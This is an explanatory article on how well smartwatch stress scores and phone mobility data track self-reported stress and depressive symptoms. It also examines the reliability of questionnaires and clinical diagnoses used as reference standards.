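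The sleep result is better, but people can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly. Lutz and Veltmann (2025), in *Associations between wearables vital parameters and self-perceived mood*, followed 53 adolescents who wore an Apple Watch for two weeks. Their mood each day was significantly associated with their own ratings of sleep quality, but not with the sleep duration recorded by the watch. Even an accurate count of hours may therefore be a poor substitute for asking people how they slept.

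The WARN-D results also may not apply to patients, because the project excluded students who had moderate to high levels of depression or were already in treatment. Among the remaining students, the severity of depressive symptoms made no significant difference to how well the watch agreed with self-report. The season may have mattered. In the two groups that took part in summer, the association for stress was weaker, and in one of them it was zero on average, while the associations for tiredness and sleep were stronger. Siepe and colleagues could only speculate about why.

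### Arousal without distress

The Garmin stress score mostly reflects how the nervous system regulates the heart. The sympathetic branch, which prepares the body for action, speeds the heart up, and the parasympathetic branch, which supports rest and digestion, slows it down. So a faster pulse can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or both.

Variations in the time between heartbeats help to distinguish parasympathetic from sympathetic activity, as van der Mee explains in *Psychophysiology in the digital age* (2023). Parasympathetic signals affect the heart in less than a second, while sympathetic signals take more than three, so rapid beat-to-beat variation mainly reflects parasympathetic activity. When this variation falls, a smartwatch tends to report more stress, although it has detected something closer to a lack of rest.

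Garmin's algorithm gives no stress score during physical activity, because exercise could be confused with stress. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* notes that posture and the body's daily rhythm may still affect the score. That may partly explain why the students' scores depended so much on the time of day.

Pleasant excitement also raises arousal, the body's general level of activation. *Are you stressed or just excited?* compared Garmin stress scores with mood ratings from 95 healthy students over 28 days. Scores were associated with positive moods of high or moderate intensity but not with negative moods, and were lower the calmer or more relaxed the students felt. Healthy students may not have been upset often enough to reveal a weak association with negative moods, but the result for calmness suggests that the score detects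 relaxation. The study concludes that the name "Stress Score" is "incorrect and misleading to consumers".

*Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues, 2023) compared a week of important exams with an ordinary week for 83 first-year medical and biomedical students. The students answered six surveys a day and wore a research wristband that recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises as sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands. In the exam week, they reported more stress, more negative feelings and fewer positive ones. Their physiological arousal fell on average, although the researchers had expected it to rise. They had fewer skin-conductance responses and a lower maximum heart rate, even after adjustment for movement, sleep, caffeine and exercise.

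Within each week, by contrast, skin-conductance responses were larger when students reported a stressful event or activity, but arousal was also higher when they were in a good mood. Tutunji and colleagues suggest that exam week contained more brief peaks of stress but less pleasant excitement, which lowered arousal overall. Their analysis only partly supports this. Lower positive mood accounted for 7.3 percent of the difference between the weeks in the size of skin-conductance responses, and did not explain the difference in their number. Long hours at a desk might explain more, if the adjustment for movement did not fully account for them. Whatever the cause, a device that equated arousal with stress would have rated exam week as less stressful than the other week.

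The wristband data contained some information about which week it was. A model trained on a student's other wristband data assigned 36.1 percent of moments to the wrong week, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The error rate was 33.5 percent with mood ratings alone and 29.9 percent with both. When the researchers trained the wristband model on other students instead, its error rate was 48.4 percent, no better than chance.

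Even the individual models may not have detected stress. Each student contributed only one exam week and one ordinary week, and the models were trained on other moments from those same two weeks. They could have distinguished the weeks by anything else that differed between them, such as the weather, which can affect skin temperature, one of the features. Training the same models to distinguish two ordinary weeks would show how much of their success did not depend on exams.

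The score does better in the laboratory. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, had 60 people rest and perform mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin watch and a chest strap that recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG). The Garmin score differed between rest and stress, and correlated with heart rate and two measures of beat-to-beat variation from the strap, which is good evidence that it reflects heart activity. But it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they were, and heart rate alone, without Garmin's extra processing, had a stronger association with their answers.

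### What "stress" refers to

A watch's stress score and its wearer's self-report may also measure different things. Siepe and colleagues use the term "semantic gap", from a 2022 study by Das Swain and colleagues, for the difference between physiological and psychological concepts of stress. In ordinary speech, "stress" can mean a source of stress such as an exam, a psychological response such as worrying about it, or a bodily response such as a racing heart. A student with a deadline may truthfully report feeling stressed while their pulse is slow, and a fever can strain the body without making someone feel stressed.

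In some laboratory experiments that deliberately stress people, subjective and bodily responses also overlap very little. The choice of reference measure therefore affects how good a sensor appears to be. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (2023) describes a finding by Das Swain and colleagues that how accurately models predicted mental wellbeing depended on how the researchers had established the "ground truth".

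The difference between a bodily response and the feeling of stress is a good reason not to expect sensor scores to match self-reports perfectly, but it doesn't justify labelling the score "stress" on a watch. Someone who reads "high stress" will usually take the word in its everyday sense, so a score that measures only a bodily response should have a name that makes this clear.

Some of the disagreement may come from the algorithm. Firstbeat Technologies, which developed it, has published a general description but not enough detail to reproduce the score. When Siepe and colleagues plotted the raw scores, they found that about 57 percent lie between 0 and 25, with an odd cluster at 25, the highest value that Garmin classes as resting rather than stressed. The researchers speculate that the company wants to avoid telling users too often that they are stressed. If the software does hold scores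 at 25 for this reason, it removes real differences between moments that no later analysis can recover.

The survey answers also contain errors. A single question cannot cover every kind of stress, and the average rating was only 2.43 out of 7, which left little room for students to report feeling calmer than usual. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a review of smartphone stress questions, found that relatively few studies had robust evidence that their questions were valid or reliable. Researchers had often adapted items from questionnaires not designed to measure stress at a particular moment.

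Random error is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. It weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If half the variation in both the ratings and the watch scores were random, the square root of the product of their reliabilities would be 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.026 would then imply a true one of 0.052, or about 0.3 percent of shared variance. For the true correlation to be even 0.3, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be below 0.01. The formula does not account for the pile-up at 25 or the low average rating, so the true association could be somewhat stronger. But hiding a close match would take much more noise than is ordinary.

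### Reasoning backwards from the body

The more general mistake is to assume that if stress raises arousal, arousal must indicate stress. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, a problem Russell Poldrack highlighted in brain scan research in 2006. A brain region that becomes active when people are afraid may also respond to many other things, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is afraid.

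In most laboratory research on emotion, researchers induce a state and then measure the body's response. Van der Mee describes a 2010 review by Kreibig of 134 such studies, which used film clips, pictures or personal memories to provoke emotions. These studies can estimate how often an angry person has a raised heart rate. Inferring anger from a watch's heart rate readings requires the reverse estimate, how often a person with a raised heart rate is angry, which depends on how common anger is and on what else raises the heart rate.

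Bayes's rule connects the two probabilities:

P(stressed | high score) = P(high score | stressed) × P(stressed) / P(high score)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a student is stressed at 10 of 100 moments during a week. Her watch gives a high score at 7 of those 10 moments. It also gives a high score at 27 of the other 90, when she has just had coffee, is laughing with friends or is watching a close football match. She is therefore stressed during 7 of the 34 high scores, or 21 percent. A high score roughly doubles the probability that she is stressed, from 10 to 21 percent, but it is wrong about four times out of five.

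The same watch would seem much more accurate in a laboratory. Suppose an experimenter makes her stressed at 50 of 100 moments and has her sit quietly at the rest. The watch still detects 70 percent of the stressful moments, or 35. Without coffee or football to cause false alarms, it gives a high score at only 5 of the 50 calm moments. That makes 35 of its 40 high scores correct, or 88 percent. This is one reason accuracy in a laboratory can be a poor guide to accuracy in daily life.

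Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, a press release about the study by Siepe and colleagues, says that students rarely reported feeling stressed when their watches indicated stress. By itself, this is weak evidence against the score. The students seldom gave high stress ratings at any time, so the statement could be true even of a fairly informative score, as it is for the imaginary student. The near-zero association is much stronger evidence, because it means scores were almost as high when students felt calm as when they felt stressed. If the watch gave a high score at 70 percent of both stressed and unstressed moments, a high score would leave the probability of stress unchanged at 10 percent.

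Context can make it more reliable to infer stress from a sensor score. A high score just before an exam is more likely to reflect stress than one at a concert, and a single question about mood would often be enough to tell whether the person is stressed. In the exam-week study, adding mood ratings to the wristband data reduced errors. But a system that has to ask how someone feels is no longer purely passive, and its accuracy may come more from the answer than from the sensor. This matters most when someone acts on the score, because each false alarm then has consequences.

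### Faces and voices

Software that infers emotion from faces depends on the same kind of reasoning. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but also express anger in many other ways and scowl when they are not angry, for example when concentrating. A program could therefore identify every scowl correctly and still detect anger poorly. The review also found that expressions varied between cultures and situations.

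Later research has not settled the dispute. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of about 0.3 between the intensity of a reported emotion and the intensity of the facial expression that theory predicts for it. This is far stronger than the association for the Garmin stress score, but it corresponds to only about 9 percent of shared variance.

Cowen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about universality the same year. They used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of facial expression tended to appear in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary local customs. But the researchers related faces to situations, such as weddings and sporting events, and did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. The network had also learned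 to label expressions from human raters, so it reproduced what observers see in a face.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested how well models trained on other people's judgements of speakers' emotions could predict the speakers' own reports. It measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the reports exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was near 0 for activation (how worked up the speakers felt) and about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was). When speakers talked about something personally important, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Models can evidently infer feelings from outward behaviour well in some situations, but a model that does so may still fail in ordinary conversation.

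### Could the watch know something the wearer doesn't?

A stress score might still be useful if it disagreed with how people feel. Siepe and colleagues cite a study by Guan and colleagues (2022) of people who wore the same model of Garmin watch when they were vaccinated. Heart rates and stress scores rose for some time afterwards, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch probably detected an immune response too mild for them to notice, which a survey would have missed.

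Garmin also describes its stress tracking as a way to study the body's fight-or-flight response, a claim about physiology rather than feelings. Even that claim is questionable, because the score relies heavily on parasympathetic activity and may rise only because the body is less relaxed. "Physiological arousal" would be a more accurate name and might cause less worry. Van der Mee told VU Amsterdam that people often believe a watch that reports stress, which can make them anxious or add to the stress they already have. She gave the example of her husband, whose heart rate rises when he plays a video game because he is excited.

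A mismatch between a score and how people feel is not, on its own, evidence that the score measures hidden strain. Researchers could test this by recording the score before, during and after events known to burden the body, such as an infection or several nights of short sleep. If the score measures physiological load, it should rise even in people who feel fine and return to normal as they recover. It should respond much less to a joke or a change of posture. Comparing it with blood tests for inflammation would help show whether it tracks the severity of an infection or only its presence.

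Chronic stress may also be easier to detect than stress in a particular half hour. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* reviews a study of 168 office workers in which skin conductance and movement predicted with 69.1 percent accuracy whether scores on a stress questionnaire had gone up or down. Another study, of 140 healthy women, identified chronic stress caused by social tension with 79 percent accuracy. But its model used sleep, physical activity and whether the women smoked as well as heart data, so we can't tell how much the heart data contributed.

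A further test is whether the score can improve on forecasts of illness based on age, fitness, resting heart rate and what people report about themselves. The comparison with resting heart rate is especially important because heart rate outperformed the Garmin score in Rosenbach and colleagues' experiment. The study would also have to last long enough for some participants to become ill. *Large-scale wearable data reveal digital phenotypes for daily-life stress detection* recorded 1,002 employees for five days and sent them another questionnaire a year later. WARN-D is better placed to run this test for depression because it combines three months of watch data with eight follow-up surveys and has set some participants aside for studies of prediction. Its researchers could use the daily surveys alone to forecast which students become depressed, then add the watch's stress score and check whether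 the forecasts improve for students whose data they had not used to build the model.

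## How closely does everyday behaviour track depressive symptoms?

Depression ought to be easier to recognise from everyday behaviour than stress is from a pulse, because its symptoms include tiredness, loss of interest and slowed movement, any of which could keep a person at home. Researchers also study depression with phone sensors more often than any other condition.

The first studies found strong correlations but in very few people. Saeb and colleagues compared two weeks of location data from 18 adults with their PHQ-9 scores. Circadian movement, a measure of how closely someone's travels follow a 24-hour rhythm, had a correlation of −0.63 with the scores. Normalized entropy and location variance each had a correlation of −0.58. People with more symptoms tended to have less regular routines and to cover less ground.

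With 18 people, a correlation of −0.63 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.23 to −0.85. A correlation must also exceed about 0.47 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.2 could reach significance only if the estimate were, by chance, more than twice the true value. The researchers tested ten features without correcting for the number of tests. Participants also completed the PHQ-9 on joining, so their answers described the two weeks before the phones started recording.

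The same group then repeated the analysis on data that another team had collected from 48 Dartmouth College students over ten weeks. *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016) reported that, among the 38 students who completed a PHQ-9 at the end, scores correlated at −0.48 with circadian movement, −0.46 with entropy and 0.43 with time at home. Correlations with scores from the start of the study were weaker.

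The associations were stronger at weekends. Entropy correlated −0.55 with the final scores when the researchers used only weekend data, and −0.34 when they used only weekday data. They had predicted this because students have to follow a timetable on weekdays, so motivation affects where they go more at weekends. The sample was too small to establish that the difference was real.

Weekend location data from early in the term predicted final PHQ-9 scores about as well as data from the last weeks, and the researchers suggested that location might give early warning of depression. But the result would be much the same if some students consistently went out less and had more symptoms than others, although that would not explain why the correlations with the first PHQ-9 faded during the term. Only seven students' scores changed by five points or more, the researchers' threshold for a clinically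 meaningful change, so the data contain little information about people becoming depressed.

### Pooling the GPS studies

*The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants. The table gives the pooled between-person correlations.

| Feature | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | I² | Prediction interval | Participants |
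|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circadian movement | −0.36 | −0.71 to 0.12 | 86% | −0.91 to 0.64 | 1,201 |
| Distance travelled | −0.25 | −0.29 to −0.21 | 0% | −0.30 to −0.20 | 1,824 |
| Normalized entropy | −0.17 | −0.29 to −0.04 | 69% | −0.44 to 0.13 | 1,849 |
| Location variance | −0.17 | −0.26 to −0.06 | 58% | −0.36 to 0.04 | 2,287 |
| Entropy | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.04 | 57% | −0.35 to 0.10 | 2,254 |
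| Number of places | −0.11 | −0.18 to −0.03 | 36% | −0.25 to 0.04 | 2,282 |
| Time at home | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 | 50% | −0.09 to 0.27 | 2,216 |
| Time moving | −0.05 | −0.21 to 0.11 | 68% | −0.45 to 0.36 | 748 |
| Speed | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.06 | 0% | −0.09 to 0.07 | 1,266 |

The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average correlation. The prediction interval is wider because it estimates where the true correlation would fall in a new study, with different people and phones. I² is the percentage of the variation between studies that is not due to chance.

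Distance travelled has the most dependable association with depressive symptoms, sharing about 6 percent of its variance with them. Time at home shares about 1 percent. For every feature except distance, the prediction interval includes zero, so a new study could find that more depressed people spend less time at home. Counting significant results can hide this uncertainty. *The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* describes lower location variance as "consistently associated" with more severe depression, but the pooled correlation is −0.17 and its prediction interval just includes zero.

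The pooled results also reverse the ranking from the early studies. Circadian movement had the strongest correlation in both of those studies, but its pooled correlation is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Distance, which was not significant in either study, has a pooled correlation of −0.25. One American project, LifeSense, supplied 1,046 of the 1,824 participants in the distance analysis, so the precise figure depends heavily on a single sample.

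Terhorst and colleagues checked the published papers against STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies, instead of using a formal tool for judging risk of bias. This is a weaker test because a paper can fully describe a badly biased study. Even so, only half of the 18 papers explained how the researchers had dealt with possible bias, and only six explained how they had handled missing data. The reviewers found no preregistration for any of the 19 studies, and only four studies had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20.

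They also tested seven features for small-study effects, and in six of them small studies gave systematically different results from large ones. For five of these, small studies tended to report stronger associations, as would happen if weak results from small samples went unpublished. The true correlations for these five features may therefore be even lower than the table suggests. For distance, small studies appear to have reported weaker associations, so selective publication probably did not inflate that figure.

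Only three studies reported within-person correlations, and they calculated them in such different ways that Terhorst and colleagues did not pool them for any feature.

### Two correlations from the same data

An invented example shows how much between-person and within-person associations can differ. Each week for three weeks, three people record their average daily hours at home and complete a depression questionnaire.

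| Person | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, retired | 20 hours, score 2 | 21 hours, score 3 | 22 hours, score 4 | 21 hours, score 3 |
| Ben, works from home | 16 hours, score 6 | 17 hours, score 7 | 18 hours, score 8 | 17 hours, score 7 |
| Carla, hospital nurse | 12 hours, score 10 | 13 hours, score 11 | 14 hours, score 12 | 13 hours, score 11 |

For each person, every extra hour at home goes with one more point on the questionnaire, so the within-person correlation is +1. But the between-person correlation is −1, because Ana has the highest average time at home and the lowest average score, while Carla has the reverse. An analyst who pooled all nine weeks without separating them by person would get a correlation of −0.88 and might conclude that staying at home protects people from depression.

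The two correlations differ because they depend on different causes. Ana's retirement and Carla's job affect their average hours at home but barely change from week to week, so they drop out when we compare each woman with herself. A week of flu can cause most of the variation in one person's weekly hours while hardly affecting their average for the year.

Screening relies on the between-person association, so a programme that flagged whoever spent the most time at home would pick Ana and miss Carla. If Ana had recovered from depression and her clinic was monitoring her for a relapse, it would rely on the within-person association instead. An extra two hours at home could then be informative even though her usual total is not. The clinic would first need to record enough ordinary weeks to know her usual total.

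The contrast between within-person and between-person correlations is less dramatic in real data. *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility* (Zhang, Folarin and colleagues, 2022) reports on 290 people in the Netherlands, Spain and the UK, all with a diagnosis of depression in the previous two years. Participants completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire every two weeks while their phones recorded their location every ten minutes. Time at home correlated with PHQ-8 scores about equally within people (0.11) and between them (0.10). Distance travelled correlated more strongly between people (−0.26) than within them (−0.08), while location entropy correlated more strongly within people (−0.15) than between them (−0.09).

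In this study, the between-person correlation was larger than the within-person correlation for seven of the 11 features, although Terhorst and colleagues write that the study found higher correlations within people than between them. Far more of the within-person correlations were statistically significant, probably because they were based on 2,341 two-week periods, while the between-person correlations were based on only 290 people.

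### Which changes first?

If people start to go out less before their mood falls, a phone might give a clinic time to intervene. Zhang and colleagues tested this with dynamic structural equation modelling, a method that separates each person's long-run average from their fluctuations and then uses the fluctuations in one period to predict those in the next. Leaving out the averages, the model for each feature has two equations:

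PHQ-8 now = a × PHQ-8 two weeks ago + b × mobility two weeks ago + error

mobility now = c × mobility two weeks ago + d × PHQ-8 two weeks ago + error

The coefficient *b* shows whether a change in mobility predicts a later change in symptoms, and *d* shows the reverse. The model includes *a* and *c* because mood and habits both persist. Without *a*, data from someone who was depressed and housebound throughout March would look like evidence that staying in predicts later depression.

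Three of the 11 features predicted later symptoms. More time at home preceded higher PHQ-8 scores (*b* = 0.09), as did lower entropy (*b* = −0.04) and sleeping in more places (*b* = 0.05). Higher PHQ-8 scores predicted a later change in only one feature, a weaker 24-hour rhythm of movement (*d* = −0.07). The previous PHQ-8 score predicted the next one (*a* between 0.45 and 0.51) much better than any phone feature did.

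Oddly, sleeping in more places was associated with fewer symptoms in the same two weeks. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of travel and suggest that people feel better on holiday and worse when they return. They could not check this because they had disguised the coordinates to protect privacy, so they could not tell a holiday hotel from a sick parent's house.

Meyerhoff, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety*, measured symptoms every three weeks in 282 American adults. Among those with several conditions, a fall in the number of places visited tended to precede a rise in depression (correlation −0.36). But so did an increase in exercise time (0.39), which does not fit the idea that people simply become less active before their mood worsens.

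Neither study can establish that staying in causes depression. A chest infection could keep someone at home for two weeks and leave them exhausted, sleeping badly and with little appetite for the next two, which would raise their scores on three of the eight PHQ-8 items. The Covid lockdowns might have helped to separate cause from effect, since governments kept people at home whatever their mood, but Leung, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Mobility Patterns and Mental Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, point out that most pandemic research relied on lockdown dates, population-level figures or people's own reports of their movements, so it could not fully test for effects in both directions.

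### Larger samples and diagnosed patients

Recent studies are much larger, but the correlations have stayed small. *Large-scale digital phenotyping* (Zhang, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared Fitbit data with PHQ-8 scores from 10,129 people, nearly all recruited in the UK. Daily steps correlated with the scores at −0.24 and heart rate at night at 0.24. With so many participants, sampling error could shift these figures by only about 0.02 either way. Even a machine-learning model that used all 46 Fitbit features explained just 15 percent of the variation in the scores.

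The researchers also sorted participants into three groups by their Fitbit data. The most active group had a median PHQ-8 score of 4. People with low activity and a low heart rate had a median of 5, while those with low activity and a high heart rate had a median of 8. Low activity by itself was therefore associated with little difference in scores. The study took a single snapshot of each person during the pandemic, so it doesn't show what happens when someone becomes less active.

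*Physical Activity Trajectories Preceding Incident Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* (Zhang, Folarin and colleagues, 2026) used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links Fitbit data to medical records. It compared 829 people in the year before their first recorded diagnosis of depression with 3,275 people of similar age, sex and body mass index who had no such diagnosis. A year before diagnosis, the first group already took 7,568 steps a day, 792 fewer than the comparison group's 8,360. By the month of diagnosis, the gap had grown to 1,109 steps.

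About 70 percent of the final gap therefore already existed a year earlier. The drop within the diagnosed group was smaller, at 428 steps a day, or about 6 percent. It first became statistically significant four months before diagnosis, when it was 145 steps. That date depends partly on sample size, since a larger study could have detected a smaller drop sooner. People often have symptoms for a long time before a doctor records a diagnosis, so many may already have been depressed by then, and the result doesn't mean that watch data revealed depression four months before the patient noticed it. The 145-step drop is also an average over hundreds of people, and is far too small to notice in one person whose daily count varies by thousands.

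Evidence from diagnosed patients is harder to combine. In *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, Alam, Haque and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 studies of people with clinical diagnoses and found their methods and outcomes too varied to pool. One of the more careful recent studies is the Finnish *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes* (Aledavood, Luong and colleagues, 2025), which compared 121 patients with 30 healthy controls. The patients had lower location variance and lower normalized entropy, but only on weekdays, which shows how easily a difference between patients and healthy people can mislead.

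This is the opposite of what Saeb, Lattie and colleagues found at Dartmouth, and employment is a likely reason. In the Finnish study, 83 percent of the controls worked full time, compared with 9.9 percent of the patients. A commute raises location variance on weekdays whatever the commuter's mood. When the researchers looked only at participants with work duties, the difference in entropy disappeared and the difference in location variance was only borderline significant. They also followed participants for up to a year, and none of the five location features in their model significantly tracked changes in PHQ-9 scores. But many participants dropped out, so the study could have missed a weak association.

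### What a correlation of 0.25 supports

Suppose we pick two people at random and guess that the one who travels less is more depressed. If distance travelled and depression both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of −0.25, the guess will be right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If we instead guess that the one who spends more time at home is more depressed, a correlation of 0.10 means we will be right 53 percent of the time.

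Correlations of this size are good evidence that depressed people, on average, travel and walk somewhat less, and they can help researchers decide how many participants a new study needs. But they are weak evidence that distance or time at home measures depression, because injury, bad weather, remote work and poverty also keep people at home. Some of these can also lower mood, which would produce a correlation even if depression had no effect on movement. Saeb and colleagues warned in 2015 that chronic illness might explain both the symptoms and the behaviour of their participants.

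Employment is the best-documented example. In the European study of 290 people, normalized entropy was more strongly associated with having a job (coefficient 0.26) than with depressive symptoms (between-person correlation −0.14). The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest the feature may be a better indicator of employment than of depression. Adjusting for employment doesn't fully solve the problem, because depression can cause people to lose their jobs, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

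Discriminant evidence is no stronger. In the UK sample, depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.79, and the Fitbit features correlated with anxiety in a similar but generally weaker pattern than with depression. Location features also vary with wellbeing in people whose movements have an obvious physical cause. *Exploring the Relationship Between Smartphone GPS Patterns and Quality of Life* followed patients with advanced cancer and their family caregivers. In some weeks, more time at home was associated with worse mental health (correlations of −0.3 or stronger). A patient who stays home after chemotherapy may well have low mood, but location data can't show whether low mood or nausea kept them there.

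Combining several features helps only if they have different causes. A new baby can keep a parent at home, reduce their daily steps, make their sleep irregular and have them walking around at night. Each of these changes was associated with depression in at least one of these studies, so a score that added them up would count one cause as four pieces of evidence. Comparing the parent with their own past would not solve this, because the baby has changed their usual routine.

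## Are questionnaires and diagnoses a good enough standard?

A phone feature may correlate weakly with the PHQ-9 because the feature is a poor measure of depression, but also because the questionnaire is, or because depression is too mixed a category for one number to describe. The reference measures therefore need the same scrutiny as the sensors.

### How many depressions are there?

The DSM-5 diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, 29 include neither of those two, so 227 different combinations qualify for the same diagnosis.

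Two patients with depression can share only one criterion, disturbed sleep, and meet it in opposite ways. One has a low mood, insomnia, a poor appetite, fatigue and feelings of worthlessness. The other has lost interest in everything, sleeps 12 hours a night, moves slowly, can't concentrate and thinks about suicide. In a sample with many patients of both kinds, hours of sleep might not correlate with depression, even if a watch measured sleep perfectly and every patient's sleep had changed.

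Eiko Fried, one of the researchers behind the smartwatch study of Dutch students, argued in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (2015) that this hidden variety is a main reason for the field's lack of progress. He cites a study that found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 patients diagnosed with depression, with the most common profile accounting for only 1.8 percent of patients. The total can exceed 227 because sleeping too little and sleeping too much, which are a single criterion in the DSM-5, can be counted as two symptoms.

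A different way of counting symptoms makes depression look much more uniform. In *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, Núñez, Delgadillo and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 2,023 Chilean adults who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, the usual cutoff for probable depression. Of the 382 combinations of symptoms that could produce such a score, only 167 occurred, and just eight covered 55.6 percent of the sample. The largest group, a quarter of the participants, had all nine symptoms. But Núñez and colleagues counted a symptom as present even if it had bothered someone on only several days in two weeks, whereas the DSM-5 requires most symptoms to be present nearly every day. A stricter threshold would probably have split the largest group into many smaller ones.

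### What the scales ask about

*Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* describes a count of more than 280 depression measures published between 1918 and 2006. Fried compared the symptoms covered by seven common scales and found that 40 percent appeared in only one.

Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, repeated the comparison using a language model, GPT-3.5, to assign each question to a symptom. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of symptoms two scales share divided by the number that appear in either. The depression scales averaged 0.57, which is the index for two scales that cover 12 and 10 symptoms and share eight (8/14). They call this moderate overlap. Fried had found weak overlap, but he distinguished 52 symptoms and they used only 23, and broader categories make any two scales look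 more alike. Neither comparison included the PHQ-9, the reference measure in many phone studies.

The choice of scale can change a study's findings. *Disentangling depression in women with diabetes* reports that associations between depression and markers of inflammation in the blood depended on the depression scale. The same could easily happen in sensor studies. Four of the nine PHQ-9 items concern sleep, energy, appetite and movement. Someone who has all four problems nearly every day scores 12, which is above the cutoff, without any low mood or loss of interest. Another person can score 12 through low mood, loss of interest, worthlessness and suicidal thoughts. A watch is far more likely to detect the first person's symptoms, which may come from having a new baby or recovering from surgery.

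Adding up a questionnaire's items makes most sense if they all reflect one underlying attribute. *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression* tested the nine DSM symptoms and found that they do not. The researchers made the set more uniform by removing several symptoms, including fatigue and appetite change, and adding irritability and unstable mood. But the resulting seven-symptom set was less reliable than the original nine, partly because it had fewer items, so making a measure of depression more uniform may also make it noisier.

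*Depression sum-scores don't add up* recommends that researchers who must use total scores collect several scales and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them. A sensor feature that correlates with the PHQ-9 but not with a scale about mood and self-criticism may be detecting poor sleep or tiredness.

### How often do clinicians agree?

A clinician's diagnosis may be no safer a standard than a questionnaire. In the DSM-5 field trials, pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients, and the reliability of the depression diagnosis was "questionable", with a kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance) of 0.28.

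kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. If they diagnosed at random, they would still agree about 58 patients, 9 with depression and 49 without. If they actually agree about 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.29. Of the 30 patients the first clinician diagnoses with depression, the second would diagnose only 15. A phone model that agreed with the first clinician about 70 patients would do as well as the second clinician, though a paper would probably call its accuracy mediocre.

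Clinicians disagree about diagnoses partly because patients may describe their symptoms differently to different people. Interviewers usually agree more when they follow a script. Even so, if a study takes one diagnosis from each patient's medical record, researchers can't tell how many of the model's apparent errors are mistakes in the record.

Many studies label everyone who scores at least 10 on the PHQ-9 as depressed. Núñez and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88 percent for this cutoff, judged against semi-structured interviews. In a sample of 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, the cutoff would correctly identify 88 of them and wrongly flag 108 of the other 900, so more than half of the people labelled depressed would not be. That share would be much smaller in a psychiatric clinic, where far more of the patients have depression.

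### One year, 4,539 people

The best recent data on how these measures relate to one another come from the Digital Mental Health Study, which the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran with Apple. *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing* (Douglas, Congdon and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,539 people who completed the intake assessment, all UCLA students or patients of its health system. Participants used an iPhone and an Apple Watch for up to 12 months, and 3,332 stayed to the end.

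Every two weeks, participants completed the PHQ-8 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. Every four weeks, they completed the Perceived Stress Scale, a questionnaire about whether life's demands exceed their ability to cope. Twice during the year, a trained interviewer also rated their depression on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, without seeing their questionnaire scores.

| Comparison | Correlation |
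|---|---|
| PHQ-8 (depression) and GAD-7 (anxiety), at intake | 0.75 |
| PHQ-9 and depression interview, on the same day | 0.81 |
| Matching items from the PHQ-9 and the interview | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| Perceived stress and depression | 0.84 |
| Perceived stress and anxiety | 0.87 |

The correlation of 0.81 is reassuring because it shows that the PHQ-9 ranks people in much the same order as a trained interviewer does. The two measures are not fully independent, since the interviewer relies largely on what the patient chooses to tell. But the PHQ-9 correlates only slightly more strongly with the interview than with an anxiety questionnaire. The correlations with perceived stress are even higher, but they appear to use each participant's average over the study, which removes much of the random error, so they are not strictly comparable with the first two.

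Such high correlations don't prove the questionnaires are bad. Depression and anxiety often occur together, and people who feel unable to cope tend to be depressed, so perfect measures would correlate too. But some of the correlation does come from the questionnaires themselves. The PHQ-8 and the GAD-7 both ask about restlessness, and someone in a low mood may answer every question more negatively.

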